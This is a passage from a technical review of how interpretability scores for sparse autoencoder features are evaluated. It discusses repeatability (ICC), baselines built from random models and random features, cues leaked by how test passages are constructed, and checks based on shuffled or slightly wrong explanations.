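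$$\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and $H_0$ is its loss when the activations are all set to zero. Zeroing a layer can raise the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores close to 1. If the three losses are 3.0, 3.2 and 11.0, the score is 0.975, although a rise of 0.2 can mean the model is much less capable.

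These scores mean little without a count of active features. Van der Ben and colleagues trained a standard SAE on the 8-billion-parameter model Apertus that recovered 99.999% of the loss. Based on the sparsity they report, about 4,080 of its 65,536 features were active at a time, nearly as many as the layer's 4,096 dimensions, so the SAE hardly simplified the layer's activations. Karvonen and colleagues found that even at equal sparsity, better reconstruction didn't reliably lead to better results on other tests, such as separating one concept from another.

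### Measuring repeatability

Any of these scores could change if someone reran the test. In the detection example, the judge answered only 20 questions. With 20 new passages and the same underlying success rates, the score would typically move by about 0.1, so the 0.75 could easily have been 0.65 or 0.85. With 100 passages of each kind, which Paulo and colleagues used in their main comparisons, it would typically move by about 0.03.

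Whether such noise matters depends on how much features really differ. The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the two:

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The variance between features reflects stable differences in their scores. The variance within features reflects how much a feature's score changes from run to run. If the first is 0.02 and the second is 0.06, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.06) = 0.25, so three quarters of the variance in the scores comes from the measurement. By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate and above 0.75 is good.

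Averaging repeated runs helps if their errors are independent. The average of nine runs would have a within-feature variance of 0.06 / 9, or about 0.007, which would raise the ICC from 0.25 to 0.75. Researchers who score each feature only once can't tell from their results that they need to average repeated runs.

### How much scores depend on the pipeline

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how repeatable simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity are in practice. They used SAEs for two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment. They then varied one part of the pipeline at a time:

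- the corpus, meaning the collection of text (the Pile, on which the SAEs were trained, another web collection called C4, Wikipedia, or computer code)
- the draw, meaning which ten of a feature's 100 strongest passages they happened to use, with five random draws
- the explainer, meaning the model that wrote the explanation (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation.

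The ICCs measure how consistently each score ranked and separated the same features when one of these changed. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
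| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection was the most stable score overall, although fuzzing was more stable across draws. Simulation and purity were stable when only the wording changed, but their ICCs across random draws were around zero, so a feature's simulation score on one draw gave essentially no information about its score on the next. An estimated ICC can be slightly negative when one feature's scores vary as much as the scores of different features.

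On all five draws, the explaining model described one Pythia feature in almost the same words, as algebraic equations and mathematical expressions. The feature's detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Researchers therefore can't check that a score is reliable by confirming that the explanations agree, which would take much less work than repeating the whole test.

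Many papers use these scores to argue that a new kind of SAE is more interpretable than an old one. To test such comparisons, van der Ben and colleagues held the pipeline fixed and scored three SAE architectures: a standard SAE; a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps a set average number of features active; and a Matryoshka SAE, which learns small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. In their detailed breakdown, architecture accounted for 3% or less of the variance in scores, except for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 15%. (Their main text gives somewhat different percentages, but the conclusion is the same.) The random draw alone accounted for more of the variance than architecture in all eight combinations of model and score, though only slightly more for detection on Apertus, at 17%.

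The difference between architectures also depended on which score was used. On Pythia, the standard SAE beat the Matryoshka SAE by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation, but the two were practically equal on fuzzing. A paper that reports one score, from one corpus and one draw, could easily attribute a difference to the architecture when it comes from the pipeline.

### Steady averages and unstable rankings

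An average over many features can be steady even if the individual scores are not. The mean detection score on Apertus stayed between 0.599 and 0.604 across the five draws, but the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another no more than random lists would. This is partly because most features had similar detection scores, so small changes could reorder them. The reordering matters a lot to someone who picks the top features to study, or to use for monitoring or steering a model, but little to someone who only wants the average.

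To measure this overlap, van der Ben and colleagues divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one of them, then divided the result by its value for random lists. They call this ratio the lift, and a lift of 1 means the lists overlap as much as expected by chance. For detection across draws, the lift of the top ten was 0.99 on Apertus and 2.09 on Pythia. When only the wording of the explanations changed, it was above 40 on both models.

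Differences between corpora are harder to interpret. As van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge, a feature may be specialised, responding clearly to something in web text but showing no clear pattern in computer code. A low ICC would then be an accurate finding about the feature. Changes in the explanation can also be informative. One Pythia feature's explanations were about bacteria and disease on three corpora and computer viruses on the fourth, with fairly high simulation scores on all four. The feature may represent a broad idea of infection that no single corpus reveals.

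Specialisation is a less convincing explanation for the differences between the Pile and C4, because both are general collections of text. Their lists of the features with the highest simulation scores still overlapped no more than would be expected by chance. The paper concludes that at least some of the corpus effect is noise from the choice of text.

The results for individual scores also depend on how this study ran the tests, and simulation may be more reliable than the table suggests. The mean simulation score on Pythia varied between −0.12 and 0.52 across the five draws, and the means on Apertus rose and fell in the same order. Independent noise in each feature's score would have mostly averaged out over more than 150 features, so something probably affected all the features in a draw, and another study might avoid it. The simulation prompt in the paper's appendix also asks for one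 number per text, although the paper describes predictions for every token. Correlations over a handful of texts are very noisy. With ten texts, unrelated numbers typically give a correlation of about 0.3 or −0.3.

Fuzzing scores in this study mostly averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, whereas Paulo and colleagues got a median of 0.76 with their pipeline. When explanations barely beat guessing, there is little real difference between features' scores for a repeat to reproduce, so the low ICCs may reflect this pipeline more than fuzzing in general. The study also covered only one layer of each model and does not claim that its results apply to every layer, architecture or scoring model.

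These are reasons to doubt the exact figures. But if details of the prompt and the sampling can change a score this much, scores from papers with different pipelines still aren't directly comparable.

### Checks and reporting

Van der Ben and colleagues propose checking a score's stability before drawing conclusions from it. Researchers would repeat the evaluation several times while changing one factor, preferably the random draw because it is the easiest to repeat, and then compute the ICC and the lift of the top features. An ICC below 0.5 or a lift below 2 is a warning against using the score for comparisons. None of the four scores in their study would pass when the random draw is varied, since the highest ICC was 0.35.

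The threshold for lift is rather lenient. Two random lists of ten from a pool of 250 features share 0.4 features on average. If the lists share one feature, the lift is about 2.6 and the check passes, even though nine of the ten features are different. Anyone who plans to rely on particular features needs a stricter standard.

Van der Ben and colleagues also propose a minimum reporting checklist. A paper should report the corpus's name, size and domain, the number of activating examples it used and how it selected them, the number of draws, the explaining model and its version, and at least one measure of stability. The checklist leaves out the scoring model, which they held fixed. Papers should report that too, because Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores on average than Llama 3.1 70B.

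Repeating the evaluation can't show whether retraining the SAE would produce the same features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points. Many features appeared in one SAE but not in another, and having a plausible explanation didn't guarantee that a feature would recur. The recurring features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text, while the others had little effect individually. A researcher who wants to build a monitor on one feature should therefore check both its score and whether it reappears after retraining.

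### Why repeatability is not enough

A score that changes at random can't be a good measure of a stable property. If the errors are random, the score's correlation with any such property can't exceed the square root of its reliability. With an ICC of 0.25, the limit is 0.5, however well-designed the test is. This is why van der Ben and colleagues treat reliability as a precondition for validity, though their study didn't examine validity itself.

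High reliability removes this limit but does not make a score valid. The number of letters in an explanation would have an ICC of 1, because every count gives the same result, but it does not show whether the explanation is true. Averaging over more draws reduces random error but not systematic error. If a judge takes its answers from cues in the test passages, or if features from a network with random weights score as well as those from a trained one, repeating the test will give the same misleading result with greater precision.

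## Scoring random models and random features

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a score that measures what a model has learned should be low for it. Such a network can therefore serve as a null baseline. Suppose 60% of the features from a trained model score above 0.8, and so do 55% of the features from a random one. A score above 0.8 then raises the odds that a feature came from the trained model by a factor of only 60/55, or about 1.09. This is very weak evidence of learning, even if repeated measurements give the same score.

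The idea goes back to work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image a classifier supposedly relied on. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) gave classifiers random weights and found that some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps, much like an edge detector, which uses no model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, turns the comparison into a statistical test. Researchers apply their method to the real model and to $B$ randomised ones, and compute

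$$\hat p = \frac{1+\#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the real model's score and $T_b$ is the score of random model $b$. If none of 19 random models does as well as the real one, $\hat p$ is 1/20, or 0.05. With a single random model it can't fall below 1/2. A small value shows that random computation rarely produces such a score, but the real model's advantage could still be tiny.

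### Random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, ran this kind of check on SAEs. They used language models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they trained SAEs on the activations of the normal version and of four altered ones:

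- The "step-0" version is the model as it was before any training.
- The fully re-randomised version replaces every weight with random noise that has the same mean and variance as the trained weights in that part of the network.
- The partly re-randomised version does the same but keeps the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that stand for each token.
- The control keeps the trained weights but feeds the model fresh noise in place of each token, so the same word looks different every time.

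They then scored 100 features from each SAE, mainly by fuzzing, in which a judge decides whether marked tokens fit a description. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Detection gave similar results. The randomised versions were also generally closer than the control to the trained model in explained variance, the usual measure of reconstruction. In the smallest Pythia models, the trained version had a clearer advantage.

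Loss recovered, which measures how well a model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its original activations, was uninformative for random models. They predict text so badly that the replacement makes little difference.

The control's poor results show that fuzzing does detect something. A feature can have an accurate description only if it responds to text consistently, and features in an untrained network can do this too. For example, the token "Stark" enters a random network as the same list of numbers every time. One feature from a fully re-randomised model was most active on that token in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another, from a partly re-randomised model, was active on "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov".

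In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that single-token features probably explain the similar scores for trained and random models, because "active on this token" is the easiest description to test. Another blamed the evaluation method and expected features from random networks to be much worse. Someone in the thread also pointed out that Bricken and colleagues had already trained an SAE on a randomised one-layer model in 2023. They found many single-token features, such as one for "span" and one for "file", and couldn't interpret the rest. According to Heap and colleagues, explanation scores did separate the trained and random versions of that small model.

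Trained models also have single-token features, so finding them doesn't show that a network is random. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* analysed 3.5 million features from five models and found that these features were concentrated in the earliest layer.

### Structure that survives random weights

A random network can have describable features because it preserves some of the structure in its input. Suppose a list of activations is the sum of a few features from a large set:

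$$\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The columns of $D$ are the feature directions, $\mathbf{z}$ holds the amount of each feature and is mostly zeros, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The directions have changed, but the same few features are present in the same amounts, and an SAE may still find them.

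Real networks also have nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested small random networks with one. These networks seemed to add sparse structure as well as preserve it. When the input was Gaussian noise, SAEs could represent the network's output almost as sparsely as when the input was built from a few features. They did not determine which effect matters more in language models.

An SAE trained on a random network may therefore describe it correctly. The feature does respond to "Stark", and a claim that a part responds to X can be true even when the network is random. But the score does not show that the network has learned a concept or does anything useful with the feature.

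How much structure survives in a random model probably depends on the data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work that found SAEs extracted far more from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. They suggest that in language, rare words tend to correspond to meanings, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork needn't be rare.

### Measuring abstractness

Heap and colleagues looked for a number that would separate features for single tokens from more abstract ones. They took the text on which a feature is most active, worked out what share $p_t$ of its total activation falls on each distinct token $t$, and computed the entropy:

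$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A feature active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, and a feature whose activation is spread evenly over eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the randomised models it tended to stay low. But entropy was highest in the control, where the features had no consistent meaning, so high entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction. Comparing entropy with fuzzing scores, feature by feature, in the 6.9-billion-parameter model was more informative. In the randomised versions, features spread over many tokens generally had poor explanations. Only the trained model also had features that were spread over many tokens but had good explanations.

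Entropy is a promising supplement to an explanation score, though Heap and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure abstractness directly. A feature that activates on "a", "an" and "the" has fairly high entropy without being abstract. A feature that activates on "bank" only when the text is about rivers has zero entropy, even though the network must use context to compute the feature.

### Scores based on tasks

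Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison with a wider range of scores. They trained SAEs on one layer of Pythia-1B and on the same layer of its step-0 version. The SAEs from the trained model had only slightly higher explanation scores but did much better on two tests that use labelled concepts.

One test was sparse probing, which picks out the feature that best separates examples of a concept from other text and measures how well a simple classifier can do with that feature alone. In the other, spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier to recognise professions from data in which, for example, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. They then remove the features most related to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions in balanced data. On most of these measures, SAEs from the random model did about as well as the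 raw activations, or worse.

Some of the difference comes from the models themselves. Classifiers that used the full raw activations, with no SAE, were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one. The trained model's activations contain more usable information about these concepts, so an equally good SAE could extract more from them. The 84% is also a reason for caution about labelled tasks, because a network that has learned nothing still preserves enough of its input to do quite well on them.

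A third test, targeted probe perturbation, ranked SAEs from the random model above those from the trained model, the reverse of the expected order. The test removes the features most relevant to one category and checks that the classifier for that category gets worse while the others don't. Karvonen and colleagues advise against reading much into this result, because the test measures changes in accuracy within one model, and classifiers on the random model start from a much lower accuracy. They are right that the two scores aren't comparable, but a lower starting point leaves less room for accuracy to fall, so it doesn't explain why the random model scored higher. The random model's classifiers may depend on a few single-token features, which are easy to remove without affecting the others.

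### Recovering known features

An SAE can also fail to learn the right features from a network that has them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested this on artificial data. They chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model. They measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest one in the SAE's dictionary, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

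When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. One of them, BatchTopK, had a close match (a similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features for each input, recovered 99.9% of the true features. The true features were therefore recoverable, but the other three types reconstructed the data fairly well almost entirely without them.

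The second version of the test is more realistic because some features are far more common than others. The rarest appeared in about one data point in 300,000 and the most common in about one in 16. All four SAEs had similar reconstruction scores, explaining about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%.

The SAEs mostly found the common features. Given the frequencies in this test, the most common 7 to 9% of features account for 50 to 60% of all feature activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance with those alone.

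Features in this data occur independently, unlike those in real networks. Korznikov and colleagues got a similar ranking on a separate benchmark with correlated features, where TopK again came closest to the true directions. But TopK's advantage may not carry over to language models. On real activations, partly random TopK SAEs came about as close to the fully trained version as partly random SAEs of other types came to theirs.

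### Random features in a trained model

No one knows the true features of a language model, so for the second experiment Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs that couldn't learn them properly. An SAE has two halves. The encoder decides how active each feature is, and the decoder holds the direction that each feature contributes to the reconstruction. They fixed or restricted one half and trained the rest as usual:

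- With a frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change. The SAE can only learn when to use them.
- With a frozen encoder, the patterns that each feature looks for are random. The SAE learns how strong a match must be to activate the feature, and what direction the feature then contributes.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

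Unlike Heap and colleagues, they ran all of these SAEs on the activations of a normal, trained language model, so the experiment tests whether a score depends on what the SAE has learned.

The paper's main comparison uses the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, measured with a detection test, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. The baselines scored 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on causal editing, while the trained SAEs scored 0.72 on both. The editing test changes features to alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that related facts, such as the language spoken there, stay the same.

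These headline figures don't all come from the same baseline. The 0.69 for probing belongs to the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing to the soft-frozen one. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features are more mixed:

| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
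| Probing with five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No baseline matched the trained SAE on every score. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature, and 20 of 30 for editing. Real differences are hard to detect with only three training runs per comparison, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that a baseline is as good as the trained SAE.

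The editing scores should also be compared with about 0.5 rather than zero. Each score is the average of two numbers, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving the others alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0 on the first and 1 on the second. One baseline on Llama explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Because the trained SAE itself barely beat doing nothing, the small gap is weak evidence about the baseline. In the middle layer of Gemma, the trained SAE reached 0.72, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is a clear failure.

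The evidence against probing with one feature is stronger. Guessing would score 0.5, and all three baselines got well over half of the trained SAE's advantage over that. Karvonen and colleagues reported about 0.65 for the same layer when they probed the raw activations instead of SAE features. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

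### How random is a soft-frozen dictionary?

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE on interpretability and editing, but it is the least random baseline. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, so a direction that starts at right angles to some true feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 would be a strong sign of learning.

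Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has less than a one in $10^{315}$ chance of lying within the allowed range of any of the 73,728 starting directions. This rules out an exact match between a soft-frozen feature and the true one, but not a partial match. They describe the adjustments as "vanishingly small", which is hard to reconcile with a limit of 37 degrees.

They chose 0.8 because ordinary SAEs also seem to stay near their starting points for a while. A tenth of the way through training, one SAE already explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and its directions still had similarities of around 0.8 with their random starting points. This is good evidence that reconstruction improves before the directions have moved far, but it doesn't show that the movement is unimportant.

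Their own results suggest that letting the directions turn matters a lot for editing. With directions drawn uniformly at random and completely frozen, the editing score was 0.56. It rose to 0.68 when they could turn by up to 18 degrees, and to 0.73 with a limit of 37 degrees. Explained variance rose from 0.43 to 0.69 and then 0.79. The score for probing with one feature stayed between 0.64 and 0.67 throughout, which is another reason to think it measures little of what the decoder learns.

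A simpler explanation for the interpretability result is that both decoder baselines restrict the half of the SAE that the score doesn't test. An explanation score tests when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and both baselines leave the encoder free to learn. The frozen encoder is a more direct check, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. The experiment therefore shows that a feature can have a good description even if its decoder direction is mostly random, which matters for steering a model with that feature. It doesn't show that random features are as easy to describe as learned ones.

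### What a random baseline can refute

If a random model gets the same score as a trained one, the score isn't evidence that the trained model's features were learned. This doesn't show that the trained features are meaningless, because two sets of features can have the same average score even if one is full of single-token features and the other contains abstract features with accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues say they aren't claiming that SAEs capture nothing beyond what a random network contains, and Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs.

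Beating the baseline doesn't prove that a score measures understanding either. Trained and untrained networks differ in many ways, including the typical size of their weights. Heap and colleagues found that on some measures the re-randomised models, which keep the overall scale of the trained weights, resembled the trained model more than the step-0 version did. A score that reflected only scale could therefore distinguish a trained model from its step-0 version and appear to pass the test. A careful comparison randomises only the structure that the score is supposed to detect and keeps as much else as possible the same.

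Random baselines are most useful for showing how much of a score random models or features would also get. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* uses one to test whether SAEs trained from different random starts learn the same directions. It found that when compute is limited, reconstruction can appear to have stopped improving while the similarity between dictionaries is still within 1.5% of the level expected for random ones.

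Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE train all three of their baselines on the same data, repeat the training where possible, and report the gap on each score separately. This would take more work than scoring the new SAE alone, but it would have exposed the weakness of single-feature probing much earlier.

Even a large gap in scores between a trained and a random model can't show whether the judge would mark down a wrong explanation. For example, the explaining model described the Stark feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, which is plainly wrong. To test whether the judge penalises such errors, researchers have to keep the feature the same and change the explanation.

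## Checking that the score depends on the explanation

The simplest way to change an explanation is to swap it for a different feature's explanation. If the score hardly falls, most of it didn't depend on the explanation. This can happen even with a capable judge, because a program builds the test passages from the feature's activations, and the way it selects, crops and marks them can reveal which passages are active.

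Chen looked directly for cues in how the test passages are built, by scoring the tests with simple rules that use only that construction and ignore both the text and the explanation. Varying the pipeline, as van der Ben and colleagues did, won't expose a cue that is present in every version. Random baselines like those of Korznikov and colleagues change the features but keep the method of building passages.

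### Counting the marked tokens

Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their explanations, stores the results of fuzzing tests, in which a language model judges whether marked tokens fit an explanation. Chen analysed 1,001 of these tests, covering 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The language models' average balanced accuracy was 0.838, while a rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969.

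Counting the marks works because the software marks active and inactive passages differently. In an active passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's highest. An inactive passage has no active tokens, so the software marks arbitrary ones. The number it marks is the average number of active tokens per active passage, rounded up. But many active tokens fall below the 30% threshold and get no mark, so inactive passages get more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9. In one test, every inactive passage had two marks and every active one had one, so counting classified all 25 passages correctly.

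The rule that reached 0.969 treats a passage as inactive if it has exactly the number of marks that the software chose for inactive passages. A judge does not know that number, so Chen also tried rules that do not need it. One treats a passage as active if it has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the same test. This rule reached 0.905. On 500 further features, it reached 0.902 and the language models reached 0.844.

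There is less evidence from a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, with only 27 tests of 12 features. The counting rule scored 0.981 with the extra information, compared with 0.794 for the language models. Without that information, the rule scored 0.837, and its lead over the language models was well within the margin of error.

Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks by rerunning the scoring software. The reconstruction is probably right, because the rerun reproduced the stored order of the passages in every test, and that order depends on the number of marks.

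A newer version of the software, delphi, has a different flaw. Chen built 32-token passages by its default rules and found that delphi always marks the 25th token of an inactive passage. Only 4.3% of active passages have a mark there, so checking that position alone gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978. In detection tests, the judge is given passages without marks, so rules based on marks cannot work.

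### Position and order

In simulation tests, the judge predicts how active the feature is on each token, and a token's position can reveal the answer. Neuronpedia crops its GPT-2 passages to 17 tokens around the point of highest activation, and in 91.3% of active passages the peak is on the ninth token. Chen found that always predicting 1 on the ninth token and 0 on the rest gave an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.386 on 49 of these features, even with the explanations.

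The score of this rule follows from a short formula:

$$r = \frac{(\mu_c-\mu_o)\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}{\sigma_a}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average activation on centre tokens, $\mu_o$ is the average on all other tokens, $\pi$ is the share of tokens that are in the centre (1/17 in this case) and $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of all the activations. Nothing in it depends on the explanation. If only centre tokens are active, it simplifies to

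$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}}$$

where $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of the centre activations divided by their mean. When the centre tokens are all equally active, $\kappa$ is 0 and the rule scores a perfect 1. When they vary by half their mean, $\kappa$ is 0.5 and the score is √(0.941/1.191), or about 0.89.

A spread of that size is realistic. Neuronpedia's tests typically combine 20 active passages with five inactive ones. If the active ones all peak at 1, the centre activations have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, half the mean. The real average is lower, at 0.732, because some peaks are off-centre and neighbouring tokens are often active too.

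For each neuron, OpenAI's released simulation data list the five most strongly activating passages first and the random ones after them. Chen used this order to make predictions for 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL, assigning 1 to every token in the first five passages and 0 to every other token. The average correlation was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the explanations. GPT-4 wasn't given the order, so it can't have used it. The result shows how much of a simulation score can come from knowing which passages activate a neuron, without knowing which tokens are responsible.

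### Do the judges use the cues?

A judge may ignore a cue that a simple rule could exploit. Neither Gemini 2.0 Flash nor Llama 3.1 70B seemed to count marks. When Chen compared active passages within the same fuzzing test, however, Gemini accepted those without a mark on the centre token 24 percentage points less often than the others. Such passages may simply be harder to judge, but Llama accepted them only 4 points less often, which could be chance.

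Chen tested this more directly by removing the cue. Each inactive passage was given the pattern of marks from an active passage of the same length, so the marks no longer carried any information. The counting rule fell to chance (0.499). Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001 from the 0.861 it had scored on the original passages in this rerun. Gemma 3 27B did slightly better without the cue, although a quarter of its responses were unusable.

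Llama's score therefore didn't come from the marks, but it may not have come entirely from the explanation either. The model judged five passages at a time and could have used similarities between the marked words in some of them. Only testing it with a different explanation can rule this out.

Chen didn't find that published rankings are wrong. Paulo and colleagues had reported a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for an SAE with about 131,000 features and 0.73 for one with about 16,000, both trained on Gemma 2 9B. The counting rule scored 0.028 lower on the larger SAE, so a judge that counted marks would have narrowed this gap. When Chen removed the cues, the gap in Llama's scores changed by only 0.004. However, Llama's scores were slightly higher for the smaller SAE both with and without the cues, so the rerun didn't reproduce the published ranking.

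Chen also tested whether the position cue changes the ranking of individual features. The judge was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. Its scores on Neuronpedia's cropped passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on passages without the position cue, and 0.51 with the scores of the centre rule. This didn't count as harm to the ranking under a criterion set in advance. The test may not be very sensitive, though. Chen tried to check its sensitivity by planting an artificial position cue, but that cue raised the scores without changing the order of the features much, so there was little reordering to detect.

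### Clean passages and shuffled explanations

To test whether a judge uses the explanation, Chen built new 64-token passages for 49 of the GPT-2 features. Half contained activity at a random position, and half were random text. The centre rule scored 0.003. Jev scored 0.331 with the correct explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and scored higher with the correct one on 46 of the 49 features. Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights are public, scored 0.194 with the correct explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

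Chen counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best rule that ignores the explanation, tested on the same passages, and the score with a shuffled explanation does not. Jev met this standard, which is good evidence that a simulation score can depend on the explanation. However, its margin over one demanding baseline, a predictor that knows each passage's true average activation, was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

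Jev scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on the clean ones. A further experiment suggested that the difference came from passage length rather than the position cue. Shortening the passages from 64 tokens to 17 raised Jev's score by 0.084, while centring the peak lowered it by 0.006. Scores from tests with different passage lengths are therefore hard to compare, even if neither test has a position cue.

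Judges trained for the task need extra care because they can learn to predict some activity without explanations. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens in Neuronpedia's passages are active. It scored 0.526 with explanations, and an identical model that never received any scored 0.438, or 83% as much. Training had taught the second model where activity tends to occur and perhaps which kinds of words tend to activate features.

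Paulo and colleagues included a similar comparison in one of their tests, surprisal scoring. A language model predicts the text of each passage twice, once after reading the explanation and once after reading a fixed placeholder. A good explanation should improve the predictions more for active passages than for inactive ones. In principle, this comparison subtracts whatever the model can predict without the explanation. But of all their tests, surprisal scoring agreed least with the others, and they thought their version could be improved.

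Chen recommends four checks for anyone who publishes these scores:

- Report the score of the best explanation-free rule on the same passages.
- Cut passages at random positions, and include the special token that marks the start of a text when computing activations. When Chen left this token out, the activations had a median correlation of only 0.08 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.98 when it was there.
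- Draw the marks for inactive passages from the same distribution as those for active passages.
- For simulation, report separately how well the judge predicts differences between tokens within a passage.

The last check uses an exact decomposition of the correlation:

$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-v)(1-\hat v)} + r_b\sqrt{v\hat v}$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the passages' averages. The share of variance between passages is $v$ for the true activations and $\hat v$ for the predictions. On the clean passages, 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 score came from the first term, so Jev was mostly identifying the right tokens. On OpenAI's neurons, Jev beat GPT-4 by 0.037, but 0.027 of that lead came from the second term. A reader who saw only the overall scores might think Jev was much better than GPT-4 at picking out tokens.

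Chen's own standard requires shuffling, but it isn't one of the four. It is the easiest check to run, since it only means repeating the same test with the explanations in a different order.

### Explanations that are slightly wrong

Shuffling usually replaces an explanation with a completely wrong one. A judge could easily tell "pets" from "legal contracts" and still give "pets" and "animals" the same score. The checks by Oikarinen and colleagues test for these smaller errors by making correct labels too broad or too narrow. These checks change the labels directly, so they test the formula behind a score on the assumption that the judge is perfect.

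Balanced accuracy, the usual measure for detection and fuzzing, failed the check for explanations that are too broad, because most features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active in 100 of 100,000 passages, and an explanation covers those 100 plus another 100 that are inactive. Half the passages it covers are errors, but these are only 0.1% of the 99,900 inactive passages, so balanced accuracy only falls from 1 to 0.9995. Testing equal numbers of active and inactive passages doesn't help, because a random sample of inactive passages will rarely include any of the errors.

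Other measures react much more strongly. The F1 score combines precision, the share of covered passages that are active, with recall, the share of active passages that are covered:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

In the example, precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, so F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. Pearson correlation falls to about 0.71.

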